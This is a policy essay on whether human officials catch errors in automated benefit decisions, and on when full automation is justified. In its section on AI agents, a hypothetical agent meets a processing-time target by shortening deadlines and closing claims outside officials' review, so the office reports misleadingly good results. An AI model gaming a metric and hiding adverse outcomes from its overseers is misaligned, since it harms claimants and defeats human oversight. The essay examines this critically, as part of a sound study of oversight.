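Wilson and colleagues share his suspicion and call the practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They point to the EU's proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn. The proposal left out systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies a reason to say that a human was "in the loop" and do nothing more.

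Poland fits Green's argument. Thousands of counsellors could correct the profiling but changed almost nothing, and it was outside institutions that ended it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a campaign group, went to court to obtain the scoring rules. The Human Rights Commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified which data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish the profiling by December 2019.

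The same history also gives a reason to disagree with him. The institutions took about five years, and the court objected to how the government had made the rules but made no finding about anyone's profile. A jobseeker put in the wrong category in 2015 could not wait that long. Only his counsellor could help him that month, and a law that stopped relying on counsellors because they usually fail would have left him without that help.

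Another reply is that the evidence is too mixed to support Green's conclusion. The Allegheny workers did resist wrong scores, and the Dutch civil servants did not trust the algorithm more than an expert. People seem to miss mistakes under particular conditions, such as when they lack time or independent information. Green could answer that agencies seldom provide better conditions and that the rules seldom require them. The second point is mostly true of the laws compared here, although the EU's AI Act does at least require human overseers to have competence, training and authority.

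His claim about legitimacy is also hard to test, because it depends on what agencies would have done without the rule. Some might have abandoned a weak system, while others would have run it with no reviewer, which British data protection law now largely allows. Institutional oversight has its own loopholes. For example, American agencies can decide that their own systems are not high-impact.

Green seems right that an agency should have to prove that its reviewers catch errors before relying on those reviewers. This does not mean giving up on human review. The EDPS similarly describes human oversight as one safeguard among several, and warns that organisations may skip proper testing if they expect people to catch the defects.

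### What makes a reviewer useful

The evidence for particular improvements varies a good deal. Much of it comes from medicine or the laboratory.

| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Judging the case before seeing the system's output | Laboratory experiments support it |
| Information from outside the system | The Allegheny study of real cases supports it |
| Simple explanations of the output | An experiment with clinicians found that they can do harm |
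| Training in AI | Trained doctors still followed wrong advice |
| More time and smaller caseloads | Field reports support it, but there is no known trial on benefit decisions |
| Authority to override without penalty | Field reports support it, but there is no known trial on benefit decisions |
| Test cases with known errors | Airports use them; for benefits they are only a proposal |
| Published override data | Only a proposal |

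The order in which an official sees a case and the machine's recommendation is easy to change. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked participants to judge defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, especially when they received it before forming their own judgement. A benefit office could therefore show the official the claim first, ask for a provisional decision and only then reveal the recommendation. This takes longer than reading a draft, so an office in a hurry will resist it.

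Human review also works only if the official has information beyond the data the software used. The Allegheny workers could compare the score with what they heard on a phone call. An official who sees only the software's data will probably repeat its mistake when that data is wrong. For a refusal based on income, independent information could come from a payslip or a call to the employer.

An office can spend more time on each case without adding staff if it checks fewer cases. Checking a million decisions for five minutes each takes about 83,000 hours. If the invented office spent the same hours only on its 100,000 adverse decisions, each would get 50 minutes, enough to telephone the claimant. The EDPS cites aviation research in which time pressure made people more likely to accept a computer's solution without looking for contrary evidence. Nobody appears to have tested how many minutes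 an official needs to check a benefit refusal.

Officials may not have in practice the authority their job descriptions give them. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to set school grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm worked. Officials who do have the power to intervene may also have a reason not to use it. The EDPS reports that many Robodebt employees processed debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded the number of notices. An office that wants officials to correct wrongful refusals should not judge them by how many files they close.

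An office could measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes by planting errors in their files. Airports already test security staff this way. The X-ray machine sometimes adds the image of a weapon to an ordinary bag and records whether staff notice it. A benefit office could mix 200 wrong refusals and 800 correct ones into a year's files, while making sure none of them reaches a real claimant. If officials correct 60 of the wrong refusals (*c* = 30%) and change 8 of the correct ones (*w* = 1%), the office can then work out whether its review removes more errors than it adds.

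Test cases would also give officials feedback, which they normally lack. Wilson and colleagues point out that in a real control loop, such as a robot's, the controller receives the result of each action. However, an official who approves a wrongful refusal learns of the mistake only if the claimant appeals and somebody passes on the result.

Published figures could let people outside the office check whether officials catch the machine's mistakes. The Dutch city that uses Avola already has an entry for the tool in its algorithm register, covering the data it uses, the caseworkers' role and the complaints procedure, according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. The study also cites earlier research that found such registers had a "disciplinary effect", because an authority that must describe its systems has to find out what it is running. A register could also show how many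 recommendations officials changed each year, and in which direction. To avoid the problem of the two offices with identical rates, it would also have to include the results of rechecking a random sample of the decisions officials had approved.

An authority that collects these figures should avoid the Polish arrangement, in which only disagreeing with the software took extra work and attracted attention. It could publish the figures by office instead of by official, and also ask for written reasons for a random sample of approvals, so that agreeing is not always easier.

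## The arguments for and against full automation

If officials often miss the software's mistakes, a government might reasonably ask why it should keep them in the process at all. Part of the answer depends on how accurate the software is, and will change as it improves. But some people would object to a fully automated refusal even if the system made fewer mistakes than any official, so a useful test of each argument is whether it would still hold against such a system.

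That system may soon exist for some tasks. Cary Coglianese, an American professor of law and political science, is among the best-known defenders of AI in government. *Assessing Automated Administration*, which he wrote with Lai (2022), cites research suggesting that an algorithm could reduce the number of defendants jailed before trial by up to 42% with no change in crime. That figure is a projection, and predicting crime is a different task from judging whether a hospital stay excuses a late claim.

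### What claimants gain from speed

Delay harms claimants too, because someone who waits a year for a disability payment has to manage without it. According to *Technological Due Process*, a 2008 article by the law professor Danielle Citron, an American federal court held in 1976 that delays in disability appeals had themselves denied applicants due process. Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that many people would prefer an automated decision to waiting years for a human one. He points to eBay, the online marketplace, which automatically settles disputes between buyers and sellers. Customers who have used the tool are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

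Unlike a dissatisfied eBay customer, however, a benefit claimant can't go elsewhere. Speed also helps most when a claim is approved. Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims a month and 8,000 of them qualify. If software pays those 8,000 overnight, the same staff have five times as long for each of the other 2,000. A quick refusal lets the claimant appeal or look for other help sooner, but she still has no money. Better software would strengthen the case for speed, but mainly for automated approvals.

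### Like cases and unlike cases

Coglianese and Lai point out that whether a disabled American receives social security benefits depends greatly on which official handles the claim. Judges' sentences vary systematically with the defendant's race. Officials also get tired, forget things and look for evidence that confirms what they already believe. A single program applies the same rule to everybody at any time of the day or week.

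*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) uses federal sentencing in the United States as an example of what can happen when people regain discretion. Judges once had to follow guidelines, which Huq describes as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences increased sharply and almost doubled in some places. Some studies also found that racial disparities grew.

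Consistency has little value, though, if the program ignores differences that matter, as Robodebt's income averaging did. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the argument that machines will be an improvement because humans are flawed. That conclusion also needs evidence about the machines.

A more accurate system would answer much, but not all, of that criticism. Huq notes that bail algorithms cannot equalise every common measure of false positives between groups at once. Somebody has to choose which inequality to accept, and applying that choice more consistently does not make it fair.

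Automation may also reduce corruption by removing clerks who could ask for a bribe to process an application sooner. Coglianese and Lai argue that an algorithm has no private interests and pursues the objective its operators set, provided that the operators act responsibly and the government supervises them. But a supplier or database administrator can still take a bribe. There are fewer of these people to watch than clerks, though one corrupt change to the code could affect every application.

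### One repair for every case

When an agency finds a mistake in its software, it can correct the code once, whereas retraining hundreds of officials takes longer and may not work. Citron applies this point to the question of what procedure the government owes people. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), a case about nine suspended American pupils, the Supreme Court refused to require full hearings for short suspensions. Hearings for the nine alone would have cost little, but schools would have had to pay for one at every later suspension. With software, an expensive investigation in one case can benefit all later claimants at almost no extra cost.

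When courts decide whether to order an expert examination of a program, Citron wants them to count all the cases the program will decide. For example, an expert might charge $100,000 to examine a benefit program and find a fault that takes $200 a year from each of 5,000 families. A court that considered only one family would compare $100,000 with $200 and refuse to order the examination, even though the fault costs the families $1 million a year in total.

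The advantage depends on somebody finding the mistake, and agencies do not look equally hard for every kind. Citron gives the example of the American no-fly list, where the government might well study and correct the matching program if a terrorist got onto a plane, but probably not if the program flagged a four-year-old. A benefits ministry has a similar reason to notice overpayments, which cost it money, before wrongful refusals, which save it money. More accurate software would not change that incentive.

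Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, who called the Emirati plan reckless, see danger in the same feature. They write that a caseworker's mistake harms one person, while an AI agent's mistake can affect thousands before anyone notices. This slightly overstates the difference, because staff in Michigan also repeated one averaging error across many cases when they followed the agency's method. Still, officials' mistakes are usually more scattered.

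This matters even if the software makes far fewer mistakes overall. For example, officials might get 20,000 of a million decisions wrong, with the errors spread roughly evenly across the population. A program might get only 1,000 wrong, but all of them among 1,200 families whose children have two registered addresses. Almost everyone is better off with the program, but it gets five out of six decisions about those families wrong and may repeat the error each time they apply. To answer Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, an agency would therefore have to look for groups in which the program fails, as well as show that it is accurate on average.

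### Payments that nobody has to request

Some people never receive a benefit because they do not know it exists or are put off by the application form. Software can find these people in government registers and pay them without an application. Officials would take far too long to do this by hand. Since 2015, Austria has paid family allowance this way after most births, using details from the civil register.

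Suppose 10,000 families qualify for an allowance of €100 a month, but only 7,500 apply. An automatic system pays the 9,600 whose records are complete, so 2,100 more families receive the money. Families also don't have to discuss their poverty face to face with a stranger. Huq raises the possibility that automated services might spare welfare recipients, a heavily stigmatised group, some of the psychological distress of claiming.

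The other 400 families must still apply, and they are likely to have the most complicated circumstances, such as a birth abroad or parents who dispute custody. If the ministry closed its counters because almost no one else needed them, these families would be worse off than before. Some of the 9,600 may also receive money by mistake and have to repay it later. A ministry can deal with both problems by continuing to accept ordinary applications and having an official handle repayments. Automatic payment depends more on complete registers than on sophisticated software, so it is already a good case for full automation.

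### A signature after five minutes

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to use a language model to cut the time needed to rule on a disputed unemployment claim from three hours to five minutes. The model reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommends a result and supplies an analysis. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs it if they agree. If they disagree, they revise the document, and the department investigates the discrepancy.

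A supporter of full automation can fairly say that removing the referee would be more honest. The transcript of a one-hour hearing runs to roughly 9,000 words, which takes about 36 minutes to read at a normal pace. If the five minutes include the referee's review, the referee cannot have read it all. Their salary adds to the cost, and their name is on the ruling if it turns out to be wrong. They also need only sign to agree, while disagreeing leads to an investigation.

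Huq adds that more process does not always help the people it is supposed to protect. He borrows the term "undue process" for extra steps that increase errors or whose burdens outweigh their benefits. He thinks human review often fits this description, and better software would strengthen his objection to it.

But nominal review is a poor reason to abandon human review. Nevada could give its referees 40 minutes per case, enough time to read the evidence before signing, and still save more than two hours on each ruling.

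### Cases the rule did not foresee

Legislators cannot anticipate every situation, so they often leave officials some freedom to depart from the usual result. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) argue that legislatures give agencies power because agencies have expertise and this kind of flexibility, and that an agency undermines its case for that power when it hands the work to software. They would let agencies use modern technology, but only tools that strengthen these qualities.

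Automation can also affect which rules an agency adopts. Citron reports an account from Massachusetts, where computer specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate. An agency may then choose a simple cut-off date over a rule with a "good reason" exception, even if the exception would have served people better.

Huq replies that a hope for mercy is a weak basis for a legal right, since mercy is by definition something no one can demand. He also points out that lawmakers often choose fixed rules to exclude further considerations. If a benefit ends at age 18, an official cannot extend it for an applicant who had an especially hard year after turning 18.

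That argument holds for people who want an exception the law does not provide, but not for the tenant who applied late after her hospital stay. The law already provides her exception, and somebody has to judge whether she qualifies for it. Huq himself accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or other normative element, and The Regulatory Review similarly excludes fundamental value choices from automation.

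A more capable system could probably recognise unusual cases better than today's software does, and pass them to a person. It could also predict accurately what most officials would decide. But where the law leaves a real choice, there may be no correct answer to measure its accuracy against, and the question is then who has the authority to choose.

### Someone who can listen

Huq begins with the case of Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who lost her chance of federal housing assistance because an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it. The case illustrates why people want a hearing. Taylor had information about herself that the system lacked, and she needed somebody who would understand it and act on it.

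In *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021), the American law professor Frank Pasquale argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights because some abstract calculation projects that they would be better off. His defence of hearings therefore doesn't depend on their results. On this view, a benefit office could not offer a poor family a quicker payment in return for waiving its right to a human hearing. The family might well accept because it needs the money.

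Huq doubts that humans always treat people with more dignity than machines do. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who ranks her in a few minutes and perhaps dislikes her. She may find an impersonal program easier to bear. Huq also thinks the desire to deal with a human may fade as later generations get used to machines.

He may be right about many claimants, but Taylor was not complaining about how the process felt. He replies that courts tolerate some errors in every system, including wrongful convictions, and that a government should improve the machine rather than correct one case at a time. An agency should repair a faulty background check, but Taylor needed somewhere to live before the repair was finished. Her case also differs from a wrongful conviction, because a wrongly convicted defendant has had a trial.

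Huq argues that when the law lists the relevant facts in advance, a claimant usually has nothing useful to add. This argument does not help much in Taylor's case either, because she objected that the system had one of the listed facts wrong.

The demand for a hearing is the objection to full automation that depends least on how often the machine errs. If a system wrongly refused only one person in 10,000, Pasquale's argument would still apply to that person. The argument would be weaker if a machine could understand a claimant's reasons. Language models can already discuss those reasons fluently, but people disagree about whether they understand them. A claimant may also reasonably want to persuade somebody who can be held to account for the decision.

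### Who has to answer, and who has to prove

Citizens should be able to trace public power to somebody they can question or remove from office. Citron worries that programmers, who have no authority to make law, change rules when they translate them into code. Agencies normally have to publish a new rule and invite comments on it. A rule that a programmer alters by accident gets no such scrutiny, although it may affect just as many people.

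Coglianese and Lai think automation may make government more accountable than vague instructions to officials do, because a machine-learning system needs an objective stated in mathematical terms. But a precise objective can be the wrong one. Britain's benefits ministry measured councils by the benefit reductions they found and left out increases, so the target was clear but did not measure whether people were paid correctly.

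Jake Stone and Brent Mittelstadt argue that better results would not be enough to make automated decisions legitimate. According to *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, MINT Lab's summary of their paper, much of the literature confuses legitimacy with fairness, accuracy, efficiency or public acceptance. They judge legitimacy instead by consent, public reason and democratic authorisation. Even if a foreign company calculated every citizen's taxes perfectly, citizens could still ask who had given it the power to tax them.

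This objection would therefore apply even if the system were more accurate, but meeting it does not require an official to approve every case. Parliament can authorise the system and name an official who must answer for the code and can suspend it. That official can explain a policy to the public far better than a clerk who signed a single decision made under it.

Citizens who contest an automated decision often have to do the state's work. In 1988 an American appeals court found computer-generated notices inadequate because they did not state which rule of thumb claimants had broken. Citron warns that even people who get a hearing may face an officer who presumes that the computer is right. Courts disqualify officers who have a personal connection to a party, but not those who trust machines too much.

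Greater accuracy could make human review less effective for the few people whom the system gets wrong. Suppose it issues 100,000 refusals, of which 100 are mistaken. All 100 people wrongly refused object, and so do 900 who were correctly refused. An officer who hears their cases will find that the system was right nine times out of ten, and may gradually stop looking for its mistakes.

Huq answers the complaint about opacity by noting that nobody can look inside an official's mind either. Officials make many decisions, such as stopping someone in the street, without giving formal reasons. Software can also help explain other software. These are fair points, but the burden of proof depends mainly on the law, not on the technology. A law can require an agency to prove a debt before collecting it, whether a person or software calculated it. Under that rule, Australia's welfare department would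 have had to find the payslips itself.

### When no decision is left to approve

The usual safeguards assume that an official can approve or reject a decision at a specific moment. With AI agents, that moment is harder to identify. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the important judgements in such systems lie in the goals, the data and the continual adjustments, so a person who reviews the final output is too late to affect them. He calls reliance on that person the "oversight fallacy".

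Santoro gives the example of an imaginary city that lets a single platform coordinate traffic, energy, policing and budgets and set its own intermediate goals. The platform sends more patrols to areas with more recorded incidents. The extra officers record more incidents there, which seem to confirm the platform's predictions. Investment moves towards neighbourhoods that already do well. No single decision looks clearly wrong, and nothing has malfunctioned.

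A benefit office could have the same problem. Suppose its manager tells an agent to reduce the average processing time, and officials must approve every refusal. The agent shortens the deadline for missing documents from 14 days to seven and closes 150 of every 1,000 claims as incomplete. These closures don't count as refusals, so no official sees them. The office reports faster decisions and fewer refusals, and the officials have correctly approved every refusal that reached them.

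A defender of agents could reply that a good log would help an investigator by showing when the deadline changed, whereas a human office may adopt such a shortcut without leaving any record. But more accurate software would not prevent the problem, because the agent did exactly what the manager had asked.

Before governments use an agent, Santoro wants them to set out what it may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when somebody must review it or shut it down. In the benefit office, the agent would not be allowed to change deadlines, and closing a claim would count as an adverse decision. Under these limits, an official would still have to decide before a claim could end. The official would also need to be able to reopen the agent's earlier steps.

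### Letting software say yes

Many of these arguments point towards a compromise in which software approves requests when the law fixes the outcome, and officials make decisions that require discretion or go against the person affected.

| | The person gets what she asked for | The office refuses, reduces or imposes something |
|---|---|---|
| The law fixes the outcome | Software decides | An official decides |
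| The law leaves a choice | An official decides | An official decides |

This division keeps most of the gains from speed and nearly all those from automatic payments. It also leaves officials more time for cases in which a mistake can make someone lose their home. The German and Finnish laws already leave to officials some decisions that need judgement, and this division would add refusals that follow from fixed rules.

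Some of those refusals hardly need a person. If a man applies for an old-age pension and correctly gives his age as 40, an official can only confirm that he is too young. A sensible version of the rule could let software refuse a claim when the applicant supplies the decisive fact and nobody disputes it, as long as he can still object. Where officials have discretion, as with late claims, software could accept those that come with a hospital letter and leave the rest to an official. This would automate part of the office's discretion, but only in the claimant's favour.

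Automation tempts governments to save money by cutting staff. Citron reports that Florida cut the workforce of its public benefits department by 43% after automating the work. A government that counts on savings of that size may not have enough people left to decide refusals properly. Applicants will also learn which answers bring automatic approval, so the office would have to check a random sample of approved applications for fraud.

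A harder problem is that a decision can be favourable to one person and adverse to another. Suppose a café applies to serve customers outside until midnight. The software finds that the pavement is wide enough, the street is in the right zone and the fee has been paid, so it issues the permit in a minute. A nurse who starts work at five in the morning sleeps directly above the tables. The permit benefits the café owner, but the noise keeps the nurse awake, and nobody consulted her before the permit was issued.

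Almost every permit inconveniences someone, so requiring an official to decide whenever a permit harms anybody would leave few decisions to the software. It would be more practical to notify the neighbours first and let the software decide only if nobody objects within, say, two weeks. If the nurse objected, an official would consider her evidence before the permit took effect. Finland's rules on objections similarly take account of whether a decision affects anybody else.

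Scarcity creates the same problem with less obvious victims. If a town has 100 subsidised nursery places and software gives the last one to a family that does not qualify, it has in effect refused the next family on the list. Huq makes this point about welfare generally, arguing that money paid to an undeserving claimant may not reach somebody who needs it. The compromise works best for benefits without a fixed budget or number of places. Where people compete for a benefit, an official would have to review the whole ranking, not only the people who missed out.

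Review on request does not help claimants who never object. Huq expects money, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, so this kind of review helps the wrong people too often. If an official decides every proposed refusal, the claimant does not have to start the process.

The benefit of having officials check proposed refusals depends on how many mistakes they catch. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 proposed refusals are wrong. If only 200 of the people affected object and reviewers correct 180 of those decisions, 820 people remain wrongly refused. If officials instead check all 10,000 cases but catch only 30% of the mistakes, 700 remain, a modest improvement for a lot of work. If they have time to telephone claimants and catch 70%, 300 remain. Those 300 people should still be able to object, though they may be less likely to do so after being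 told that an official has already checked their case.

A tenant might ask for "housing benefit" without naming an amount and receive €300 a month instead of the €450 she is due. Even careful officials would miss the error, because nobody reviews a claim the software has granted, and she has no reason to suspect a mistake. To find such errors, the office would have to recheck a sample of its grants for underpayment as well as fraud.
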